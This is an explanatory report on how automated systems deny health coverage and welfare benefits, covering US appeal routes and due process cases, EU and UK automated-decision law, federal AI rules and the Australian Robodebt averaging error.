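# Contesting Algorithmic Denials of Health Coverage and Welfare Benefits

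## How software denies care and benefits, and what contesting a denial requires

Health insurers and government agencies use software to help decide who gets care, who gets money, and who has to pay money back. An adverse decision refuses, cuts or ends care or a benefit, or demands repayment. People usually have a formal right to appeal such a decision. Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge the decision as wrong and have it changed.

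### Medicare, Medicaid and prior authorization

Many of the disputes come from two American public insurance programmes. Medicare covers people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Members can choose traditional Medicare, in which the government insures them and pays hospitals and doctors for each service, or Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member to provide the Medicare benefits. *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, 2026) puts enrolment in these private plans at 35 million people, 55 percent of those eligible. Because the payment is fixed, the insurer saves money whenever it declines to cover a service, whether or not the patient needed it.

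Medicaid covers people with low incomes. States run it within federal rules, and many hire private managed care plans to administer the coverage. Medicaid pays for doctors and hospitals, and also for long-term help with daily living, often at home.

Insurers pay for some care only if the doctor or hospital gets their approval first, a requirement called prior authorization. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF, found that 99 percent of Medicare Advantage members face this requirement for some services, mostly expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Traditional Medicare requires prior authorization for only a short list of services. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of the nearly 53 million requests, or 7.7 percent.

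Newer denial rates look higher. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives denial rates for standard requests of 12 percent in Medicare Advantage, 14 percent in Medicaid managed care and 18 percent in the Affordable Care Act's federal insurance marketplace. These figures come from the largest insurers' own postings and exclude urgent requests, so the increase from 7.7 to 12 percent is not a reliable measure of how much denial rates grew.

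Post-acute care is the care a patient receives after a hospital stay, in a skilled nursing facility, a rehabilitation hospital or at home. Disputes over it are common because the question is usually how much longer someone needs help, and competent clinicians can disagree about that.

### From request to refusal

Ruth, a hypothetical 81-year-old with a Medicare Advantage plan, has just had surgery for a broken hip. Her surgeon wants her to spend three weeks in a skilled nursing facility. Hospital staff gather her records and send the request to the plan. Software may already have filled in the form and written the supporting letter. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report from MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, cites a case study in which generative AI cut the time needed to draft such a letter for orthopaedic surgery from one or two hours to ten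 minutes.

At the plan, software turns the fax or form into structured data, checks that nothing is missing and routes the request. A rule engine may compare Ruth's diagnosis and therapy notes with the plan's clinical criteria, and a prediction tool may estimate how many days patients like her usually stay. If everything matches, the plan can approve the request within seconds without anyone reading the file. Otherwise the request goes to a nurse or doctor, who can approve it, ask for more records, refuse it, or allow ten days instead of twenty-one. Allowing fewer days is also an adverse decision. Software may then draft the letter.

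Insurers also review care while the patient is receiving it (concurrent review) and afterward (retrospective review), as KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains. So the plan can approve Ruth's stay and still cut it short on day nine.

The states and plans that spoke to MACPAC about automated decisions said that their tools only approve requests or refer them to a clinician, and that only people deny requests on medical grounds. One state automated denials for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form. These are the operators' own accounts, and even if they are accurate, a tool that cannot deny a request on medical grounds can still influence the person who decides. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that when AI assembles the evidence and writes the summary, the medical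 reviewer may begin with a preconceived idea of the right answer.

A benefit claim often involves no doctor. Suppose Daniel, a delivery driver, applies for Medicaid. According to CHAI (2026), a coalition of public and private organizations working on health AI, eligibility has traditionally depended on income, household, residence and the category a person falls into. The state's software looks up Daniel's wages, compares them with his form and checks whether he is under the income limit. His pay varies from week to week, so the income on his Medicaid form differs slightly from that on his food aid application. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that such a small discrepancy can cause eligible people to lose their benefits. The system requests payslips from Daniel. He misses the deadline, and the system closes his case and prints the notice.

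If Daniel is approved, the state may later give him a risk score, which ranks him by his predicted likelihood of error or fraud, and use it to select him for investigation. An investigator may then demand money back. From 2027, stricter Medicaid work requirements will also make many adults show that they work, train, study or volunteer, or that they are exempt. These repeated decisions give the state more chances to make a mistake about Daniel. CHAI describes them as continuous adjudication in place of a one-time determination.

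### Fixed rules, predictions and AI agents

The simplest systems apply fixed if-then rules (if monthly income exceeds this figure, refuse) and output a yes, a no, an amount or a referral. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone who has both the rule and the inputs can redo the calculation by hand. States and managed care plans told MACPAC about rule-based tools more often than any other kind. These tools are easy to inspect, but they can still go wrong. One advocate told the commission that a coding error in a state's prior authorization algorithm had led to denials for large numbers of people. A rule can also be wrong even when it is coded correctly, as in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts from averaged annual income.

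Statistical prediction systems find patterns in past cases and output a number, such as a probability of fraud or an expected length of stay. nH Predict, for example, estimates how long patients will need post-acute care. Someone still has to decide what score triggers an investigation or when a predicted discharge date ends coverage. Predictions that are accurate on average can still be badly wrong for an individual, such as a patient who lives alone up two flights of stairs. Their usefulness also depends on what the designers chose to predict. KFF describes a study of algorithms that used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. These algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, because the health system had spent less on them as a result of their having less access to care. Past denials are risky training data for a similar reason. Mello and colleagues point out that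 a tool trained on them treats the insurer's old refusals as correct.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out several steps of a task, such as summarising a file, requesting missing records and drafting a refusal. BCG, a consultancy that advises insurers, makes the commercial case for agents in *How AI Agents Cut Costs for Health Insurers* (2026). It argues that fixed rules suit predictable work, but most insurance work involves judgement, messy documents and exceptions, so agents should analyse the data and suggest the next action under human supervision. Agents can also work for the claimant. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits* asks whether they should submit applications for food aid, conduct eligibility interviews by voice, or watch payroll data and report changes to the state. The company says much of this is already technically possible,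 but states lack specific guidance on where agents fit in.

Insurers used such tools widely even before agents became common. In a 2024 survey of large health insurers that Mello and colleagues cite, 37 percent reported using AI for prior authorization and 44 percent for deciding claims. In practice, a single decision can involve several kinds of tool. An agent may read Ruth's file, pass a few facts to a prediction tool and run the result through a fixed rule, and a mistake at any step can produce the same refusal.

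### Explanation, recourse and contestability

Suppose that Daniel's refusal was a plain error because the wage database merged his record with that of another man who has the same name and earns more. An explanation of the decision would be that his income is over the limit. Recourse, meaning what he could change about himself to get a different answer next time, would be to earn $300 a month less. Both accurately reflect how the system works, but they don't help Daniel, who needs to see the wage record because the income isn't his.

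Regulators increasingly require contestability without settling what it means. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Walsh, Leihn and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "mandatory, yet ill-defined" safeguard. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) deliberately define it narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which for them includes having it reviewed, corrected or rerun. Information meets their triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review, and their overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their definition requires only that the information meet the triggering standard. For example, someone denied benefits should be able to get a review by pointing to a wage record with someone else's birth date on it,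 without first having to prove their income.

They also stress that the relationship is adversarial. Someone who asks for recourse accepts the decision and wants advice, while someone who contests it thinks the institution made a mistake, which the institution may have reasons to hide. Advice about the future concerns things a person can change, such as qualifications or savings, but evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as age or race. An agency that chooses which facts to disclose can therefore give people useful advice while withholding the evidence they need to contest a decision.

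*Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink and colleagues' design study of AI in public use, defines contestable AI more widely, as systems that are "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", within a continuing procedure that connects the people affected with the people in control. On this view, people like Daniel should have been able to object when the state chose to match wage records by name, not only after a refusal. The study also cites Sarra's argument that a human in the loop is insufficient if the affected person and the official cannot exchange arguments.

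Huang and Grote think that this conflates two questions. One is whether a state should use name-matching at all, which concerns everyone it covers and which experts have to answer with test results and audits. The other is whether the state matched Daniel correctly, which concerns Daniel, and he needs information that a layperson can use. This distinction is useful to anyone deciding what to put in a denial letter. But the narrow definition supplies only half of what a person needs, because information is of little use without somewhere to take it. Huang and Grote allow for this by calling the information a "basis" that still depends on legal and other background conditions.

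The wider view has had less influence on how institutions think. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics, found that a majority treated contesting as something done after a decision, like an appeal, rather than something to design into the system. Actual disputes are messier than either definition suggests. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traced 43 disputes across many fields and found long exchanges in which institutions denied responsibility, restricted the challenge or made partial concessions, and challengers returned with new demands.

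### Five ways a challenge fails

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) divides the path from decision to correction into stages and names the failure that can occur at each. The denials described below are invented examples.

1. The person gets no reason. A plan refuses a powered wheelchair in a one-line letter: "Your request has not been approved."
2. The person gets a reason but can't check it. A state cuts a man's home care from 40 hours a week to 28 because his assessed need is "level 3". He understands the sentence perfectly well. He can't see which answers produced the 3, or how many hours the state gives other people in his condition.
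3. The person has evidence and nowhere to take it. An agency's fraud filter freezes a woman's unemployment payments, and she has bank statements that disprove the suspicion. The agency classes the freeze as "pending" and accepts appeals only against final decisions.
4. There is a forum, but it has no standard. A patient appeals for ten more days of rehabilitation. The plan has never published what counts as enough progress, and the panel replies that it agrees with the first reviewer.
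5. The person wins and nothing changes. A hearing officer rules that the agency counted a pension that ended two years ago. The agency restores the benefit, leaves the old record in its database, and cuts the benefit again the next month.

Each stage depends on the one before it, so fixing one stage doesn't help people stuck at a later one. A better-written letter would do little for the man with the level 3 assessment. Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on the first failure, through duties to explain. He gives most attention to the second, which was the main obstacle in most of the 168 legal cases in the analysis. Court cases are a poor way to count the other failures, though, because many people affected by them may never reach court. The wheelchair applicant with the one-line letter may never find out that she has a case, and the woman with the frozen payments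 may never find a lawyer. The list helps locate a problem but doesn't show which problem is the most common.

### The case for automation and the case against

Payers have good reasons to check requests and to automate the checks. Estimates of wasteful spending in American health care run from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year, according to MACPAC, a range so wide that they can only be rough. A more solid figure comes from KFF, which reports that prior authorization for regularly scheduled, non-emergency ambulance trips saved traditional Medicare about $650 million over four years. Benefit agencies, by contrast, have too few staff. Route Fifty's *How states can prepare to leverage AI for benefits eligibility* (2025) describes caseworkers falling further behind as they check the incomes of people with irregular jobs. Software that quickly approves the easy cases helps those applicants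 and may free caseworkers to review the hard ones.

The human process that software replaces also made mistakes. Mello and colleagues point to evidence that many claim denials are erroneous, whether they come from human reviewers or older algorithms, and a person wrongly refused is no better off in either case.

A mistake in the code can harm more people than a clerk's misreading of a rule because it affects everyone the program covers, and it can run for a long time before anyone notices. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over the algorithm it used to set home care, told Axios that thousands of residents lost hours of care and that for more than a year and a half the state had no employee who could explain how the algorithm worked. Automation also makes each review cheaper, which lets an insurer review more requests and refuse more of them. Most people don't appeal.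 KFF found that only 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 were appealed.

No one yet knows how often automation itself causes wrongful denials. A US Senate subcommittee found that one insurer's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022 while the insurer was automating its reviews, but the timing alone doesn't show that automation caused the increase. MACPAC reports that no study has yet compared denial rates, or wrongful denial rates, with and without automation. The advocacy group TechTonic Justice estimates that AI-related decisions in Medicaid reach 73 million low-income people. That estimate uses a broad definition of AI and counts people exposed to these decisions, whether or not they were harmed.

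An algorithm's scale can help people challenge its decisions. Stewart observes that a lawyer can't cross-examine an algorithm like a caseworker, but that an algorithm makes identical decisions across thousands of cases, which leaves a pattern outsiders can check. If the agency or insurer allows it, outsiders can also change one input and rerun the case to see whether the result changes. This works well for fixed rules and most scores, but less well for an AI agent that may write a different summary of the same file each time.

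## Finding out which appeal rights apply

In the United States, a person's appeal rights depend on which programme pays and who made the decision, and usually not on the kind of software involved. If a Medicare Advantage plan cuts short Ruth's stay in a nursing facility, she has five levels of appeal, the last in federal court. A younger patient who had the same surgery but is covered by an employer's health plan would face different deadlines and a different reviewer, even if both insurers used the same prediction tool. Daniel, whose state closed his Medicaid case over missing payslips, can ask for a state hearing and may be able to keep his coverage until the hearing is over.

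The first step is to check the denial letter for the programme, the date, and whether a government agency or a private company made the decision. Appeals against a refusal to cover one service often follow a different route from appeals against a finding that the person doesn't qualify for the programme at all. US law protects people more strongly when a decision takes away something they already have than when it refuses something new, and that protection starts with the Constitution.

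### Due process before a benefit is cut

The Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this protects welfare payments, so the state must offer a hearing before it stops them. The hearing can be informal, but the recipient must get timely notice detailing the reasons, and a chance to confront adverse witnesses and to present evidence and arguments in person. The state doesn't have to supply a lawyer, but it must let the recipient bring one. The Court required the hearing to come first because people who qualify for welfare have little else to live on and can't wait months to be repaid.

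Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend that rule to Social Security disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since 1968. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire about his health, and the state agency that monitored his condition concluded that his disability had ended. He argued that he should have had a hearing before the payments stopped. To decide what process the government owed him, the Court weighed three factors:

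1. the private interest that the government's action affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and the probable value of additional safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Eldridge lost because disability benefits don't depend on financial need, the decision rested largely on doctors' written reports, and he had been able to see a summary of the evidence and answer it in writing. He could also get a full hearing afterward, with back pay if he won. The two sides gave the Court reversal rates ranging from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of those appealed to a late stage, but the Court found such bare statistics of limited use.

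### Applying the three factors to an automated cut

In the earlier example, a state cut a man's home care from 40 hours a week to 28 because his assessed need was "level 3". This section assumes that Medicaid pays for the care and that an algorithm calculated the level from answers a nurse entered about him in a form. The letter gives him the level and the new hours, and the cut starts in ten days.

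His interest looks much more like a welfare recipient's than Eldridge's. His income is low enough for Medicaid, so he probably can't hire someone to cover the missing twelve hours. Back pay also couldn't replace the help getting out of bed that he missed last March.

The second factor is harder. Under *Mathews*, courts consider the risk of error across the general run of cases, so the state could argue that the algorithm treats everyone consistently and is usually right. It would need evidence for that, and an agency that has never checked the scores against a careful reassessment has none. The man's best argument concerns the additional safeguard because, unlike Eldridge, he doesn't know what he has to answer. If the nurse recorded that he walks unaided, and he can't, the letter doesn't reveal the mistake, but giving him the answers and the scoring rule would. A hearing without them would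 add much less, because he would have nothing specific to dispute and the hearing officer might understand the score no better than he does.

On the third factor, the state would have to pay for hearing officers and for twelve more hours of care a week until the hearing. Those costs become large if a new algorithm cuts care for thousands of people at once. Printing the man's answers and the rule costs almost nothing. If the state promised a vendor to keep the rule secret, that seems a weak reason to withhold it, because the state chose to sign the contract.

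The factors give him a strong claim to the answers, the rule and a hearing before the cut. The claim would be weaker, and the case close to *Mathews* itself, if the same algorithm reduced a benefit that didn't depend on need, the recipient could see the whole file, and a later payment could make up the loss.

Someone challenging a Medicaid decision may not need the Constitution to get a hearing, because Medicaid regulations already provide one. The constitutional argument is more useful for attacking a notice that the person can't check. It is less certain for first-time applicants, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants, as opposed to current recipients, have a property interest in a benefit.

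### The ordinary routes in four kinds of coverage

The table gives the general federal rules. Those for Medicare Advantage and Medicaid are in Parts 422, 431 and 438 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Those for employer and individual plans come from federal rules on claims and on external review, which is independent review by an outside organization. Some states and plans allow more time or decide faster, and shorter limits apply to some drugs.

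| Coverage and step | Who decides | Time to file | Time to decide | Do benefits continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, level 1 | The plan | 65 days from the notice | 30 days before care, 60 days for payment, 72 hours if urgent | Generally no |
| Medicare Advantage, level 2 | Independent review entity under contract to Medicare | Plan forwards the case automatically | Same as level 1 | Generally no |
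| Medicare Advantage, level 3 | Administrative law judge or attorney adjudicator | 60 days; minimum amount in dispute | No fixed limit | Generally no |
| Medicare Advantage, level 4 | Medicare Appeals Council | 60 days | No fixed limit | Generally no |
| Medicare Advantage, level 5 | Federal district court | 60 days; higher minimum amount | No fixed limit | Generally no |
| Medicaid managed care, plan appeal | The plan | 60 days from the notice | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | Yes, for care already authorized, if the member asks in time |
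| Medicaid managed care, state hearing | State hearing officer | Up to 120 days after the plan's decision | Usually 90 days, counting the plan's time | Yes, if the member asks again within 10 days |
| Medicaid eligibility, or care the state pays for directly | State hearing officer | Set by the state, up to 90 days | Usually 90 days | Yes, if the person asks before the change takes effect |
| Employer plan, internal appeal | The plan or its administrator | 180 days | 30 days before care, 60 days after care, 72 hours if urgent | Yes, for an approved course of treatment |
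| Employer plan, external review | Independent review organization | 4 months | 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent | No general federal right |
| Individual market plan, internal appeal | The insurer | 180 days | 30 days before care, 60 days after care, 72 hours if urgent | Yes, for an approved course of treatment |
| Individual market plan, external review | Independent review organization | At least 4 months | 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent | No general federal right |

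Ruth does not have to start all five levels of appeal herself. She or her doctor must file the first appeal, but if the plan upholds any part of its refusal, it must send the case to the independent reviewer. If her doctor tells the plan that waiting could seriously harm her, the plan has to use the 72-hour track. She can also use a separate, faster appeal when a nursing stay is about to end.

Medicaid has the most generous rules for continuing benefits during an appeal, but that protection is also the easiest to lose. A managed care member who wants to keep existing services generally must ask within ten days of the date the plan sends the notice, or by the date the cut takes effect if that is later. The 60 days in the table is the limit for appealing, so someone who appeals on day 30 has a valid appeal but may have no care while it is pending. The original authorization must also still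 be in effect when the member asks. If a plan lets a six-month approval for home care expire and then issues a smaller one, a member who asks after that may be too late to keep the original amount of care. Once the plan continues the care, it must keep providing it until the member withdraws the appeal, loses the state hearing, or loses the plan appeal and doesn't ask in time for a hearing and further continuation. If the member loses, the state may be able to recover the cost of the extra care, a risk that deters some people with good cases.

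External review mainly covers refusals that involve medical judgement, such as whether care was necessary or experimental. A plan can often avoid it by saying that its contract excludes the treatment. Some older employer and individual plans, which the Affordable Care Act exempted from many of its rules, don't have to offer external review.

### When the decision-maker is a private insurer

Constitutional due process applies to governments, but most of the plans in the table are run by private companies. The Supreme Court considered a very similar situation in *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999). Pennsylvania let insurers withhold payment for injured workers' treatment while a reviewer decided whether the treatment was necessary. The Court held that the insurers' decisions to withhold payment were private, even though state law authorized and regulated them, so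 the Constitution didn't require notice or a hearing first.

Medicare Advantage is less clear because the insurer is delivering a federal benefit with federal money. In *Grijalva v. Shalala* (1998), a federal appeals court held that denials by Medicare's private plans counted as government action. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside the next year and told the lower courts to reconsider in light of *Sullivan* and new Medicare legislation. Ruth is therefore safest relying on the Medicare statute and regulations. Medicaid members are in a stronger position because they can take a plan's refusal to a state hearing, which the state has to run fairly.

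The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law that governs most employer plans, displaces much of the state law that patients might otherwise use. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), two Texas patients sued under a state law that made insurers liable for careless coverage decisions. One had a severe reaction to a cheaper drug that his plan required him to try first. The other left hospital after surgery because the plan's discharge nurse decided that she didn't meet its criteria for a longer stay, and complications sent her back. The Supreme Court unanimously held that ERISA displaced both claims. Patients in their position can sue for the value of the benefit, and perhaps legal fees, but generally can't get compensation for the injury. An insurer that refuses a $2,000 hospital stay therefore risks little more than $2,000, even if the patient is harmed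 as a result.

Federal standards also override state law for Medicare Advantage plans, except for state laws on licensing and solvency. Courts disagree about how far this bars ordinary contract and negligence claims. As a result, state laws on AI in coverage review may not apply to Medicare Advantage at all. They generally don't apply to employer plans that pay claims from the employer's own funds either.

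Even a patient with a good federal claim usually has to exhaust the internal appeals before going to court. This rule makes sense because the plan may correct its mistake and the appeal produces a record for the judge, but it is hard on someone who needs three weeks of rehabilitation now. It also makes it difficult to challenge an algorithm as a whole, since each patient has to finish an individual appeal that may never address how the algorithm works.

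People don't always have to finish their appeals before suing. Eldridge hadn't finished his, but the Supreme Court let him sue because his complaint about the procedure was separate from whether he was disabled, and because winning later couldn't fully repair the harm of losing the money first. For employer and individual plans, federal rules generally treat the internal appeal as finished if the plan breaks the claims procedure in more than a minor way, for example by missing its own deadline without good reason. Keeping the envelope and noting the date of every call can help show that a plan missed a deadline.

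### Rights in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European law, unlike American law, gives people some rights specifically because a decision was automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the organization must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Benefits agencies will usually rely on such a law, so a claimant should check the national statute as well as the GDPR.

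If Daniel lived in the EU, Article 22 would clearly cover a computer closing his case without any official looking at it. But if a caseworker clicked "approve", the agency could say that the decision wasn't solely automated. The EU's highest court has limited that defence for some scores in its *SCHUFA* ruling.

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. The list includes AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The insurance entry doesn't mention refusing a claim, so a privately insured patient may get less protection from the Act than someone on public benefits.

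Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision based on such a system the right to a clear explanation from the organization using it. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right applies even when a human is involved in the decision, and that it adds to Article 22 without replacing it. Article 86 does not give the person a right to have the decision changed. Daniel could learn that his claim was denied because of a wage record, but he would still need Article 22 or an ordinary national appeal to get the record corrected.

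The AI Act also has exceptions. The provider of a listed system can conclude that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task, although this exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplifies the registration of such exempted systems, but the provider must still document its reasoning and authorities can ask to see it. The Act also doesn't treat software as AI if it only executes rules that people wrote. A simple formula that wrongly cuts thousands of benefits could therefore fall outside the Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR would still cover it if no official took part in the decision.

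The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus also postponed the obligations for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The obligations for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

The postponement's effect on Article 86 is less clear. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide from a German law firm, locates the postponed rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows the Act's general application date as unchanged, apart from provisions with their own dates. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A claimant can cite Article 86 now, but an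 agency can reasonably reply that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. Until then, claimants have a firmer basis in Article 22 of the GDPR.

The Omnibus amends the AI Act and two product safety regulations but leaves Article 22 unchanged. It was one part of a wider package, described by White & Case, that the European Commission published in November 2025. Another part, a separate bill, proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and making clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Anyone who plans to rely on Article 22 should check that bill's progress.

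The United Kingdom has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 in UK law with four new articles. Organizations may now make significant decisions automatically in many more circumstances, provided that they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including the health data used in many disability claims. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which should make it harder for organizations to avoid these rules by having a caseworker approve everything in seconds. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to British agencies, so Daniel would have no equivalent of Article 86 in the UK.

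### What US federal agencies must offer

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The closest is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, also known by its number, M-25-21. It sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. AI used to allocate care in public insurance, decide on benefits or continued eligibility, or detect benefit fraud is presumed to be high-impact.

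For these uses, agencies must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and arrange human oversight. They must also offer the people affected a prompt human review and a way to appeal, though only "when appropriate". An agency can adapt an existing appeals process, and it should avoid burdening people unnecessarily. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. Limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

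The memorandum doesn't apply to much of what this report's hypothetical claimants face. It governs AI used by or for federal agencies, so it doesn't cover a state's own Medicaid software or set general rules for private insurers. Like the EU's AI Act, it excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. It also creates no rights for the public, so someone whom the Social Security Administration turns down can use that agency's ordinary appeals but can't sue it for skipping the memorandum's human review.

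Compliance has been uneven. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, where agencies list their AI uses, and found that more than 85 percent of those in operation lacked some of the required information on managing risk. The inventories contain especially little information on appeals. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which uses the budget office's file, agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 of the 445 uses. They listed the process as in progress for 78 and not applicable for 34, and gave no answer for 317.

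Those figures may somewhat overstate the problem. A blank entry doesn't prove that no appeal exists, the 445 include systems that agencies haven't put into use yet, and the count may miss updates made around the April deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had by then filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The State Department's updated inventory still had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicare and Medicaid, had not posted an update.

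The health department listed nearly 450 AI uses but classified only two as high-impact, neither yet in operation, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Veterans Affairs classified 59 percent of its uses as high-impact. The health department judged that another 13 uses fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but didn't meet the definition. Agencies across the government made 110 such exceptions, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, and many agencies justified them by saying that the AI wasn't a principal basis for the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called that test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, said it would be much easier to determine whether AI played any part in the decision.

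Friedler's argument is stronger. An AI summary can influence a refusal even when no one can tell whether it was the principal basis, and the current wording lets the agency decide that question in its own case. A narrower definition does serve a purpose, because it excludes routine uses such as mail sorting that don't need a formal appeal. But the agency should not get the benefit of the doubt when a use might determine whether someone has food this month.

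The most detailed official reading of "principal basis" concerns job applications. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026) advises that AI generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the underlying record and reaches a decision that the record justifies. If officials merely ratify the output, or copy the AI's rationale without checking it, the use is high-impact even if a human signed the decision. The advice doesn't bind benefit agencies, but the same test would work well in a benefits appeal, where a claimant can ask which documents the official opened and whether the reasons in the file go beyond the software's text.

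Finding out whether AI was involved can be the harder part. The inventories list only the systems that agencies report, and agencies don't always report them all. GAO, the federal audit office, found that the tax agency's inventory omitted several AI-enabled tools that officials said the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases. Finding nothing in an agency's inventory therefore doesn't show that a person made the decision, so a claimant should ask the agency directly whether it used AI.

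## Checking that the automated rule matches the legal test

Most appeals are about one person's facts. The claimant argues that wages counted as hers belong to someone else, or that she still can't climb stairs, and a reviewer decides whether she is right. Such an appeal doesn't help if the software has the facts right but applies a test that isn't in the law, because a reviewer who uses the same rule will get the same wrong answer. The first check on any automated decision is therefore to compare the program's rule with the statute, regulation or insurance contract.

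Mismatches between the automated rule and the legal test led to unlawful debts against about 433,000 people in Australia and tens of thousands of false findings of fraud in Michigan.

### Robodebt's averaging error

Australia calculates unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and each payment depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the national benefits office. From July 2015 to November 2019, under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government checked those reports against income records from the tax office. The tax records gave totals for longer periods, so the software divided each total into equal fortnightly amounts and compared them with what the person had reported.

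Suppose a shop assistant earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her shifts and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. Her employer still lists her as an employee, so the tax record shows A$26,000 for the whole year, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight.

| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Correct benefit reduction | Reduction under averaging |
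|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights working, no benefit | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None | None |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$0 | (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = A$425 |

She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of 13 × A$425 = A$5,525. She reported her income accurately every time, and the tax office has the correct figure for her annual wages. The error arises only because averaging moves half of those wages into a period when she wasn't working.

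Averaging can also understate a real debt. If she had claimed benefit during the 13 fortnights she worked and reported no income, averaging would have put the overpayment at A$425 a fortnight. The correct figure would be A$925, or her whole benefit if that was smaller. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

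### Making recipients disprove the debt

Justice Murphy (2021) describes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* how the averaged figure became a debt. The system first sent a letter telling the person to confirm or update their income by a deadline. If the person sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, the software assumed that their old reports were wrong and the average was right. It then sent a demand for payment. The government could take the money from tax refunds and bank accounts, and it also used private debt collectors.

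Many people struggled to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, though legally they shouldn't have needed to. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that Terry Carney, a long-serving member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, repeatedly ruled that recipients did not have to supply payslips to avoid a debt. The government also already held the fortnightly reports that people had filed at the time, which were evidence against the average.

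A mismatch with tax records is a sensible reason for the government to ask questions, and some of the people it questioned had been overpaid. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the later class action got no money from its first settlement, largely because officials had calculated their final debts from payslips, bank statements and similar records. The programme was unlawful only where it treated an average as proof without evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

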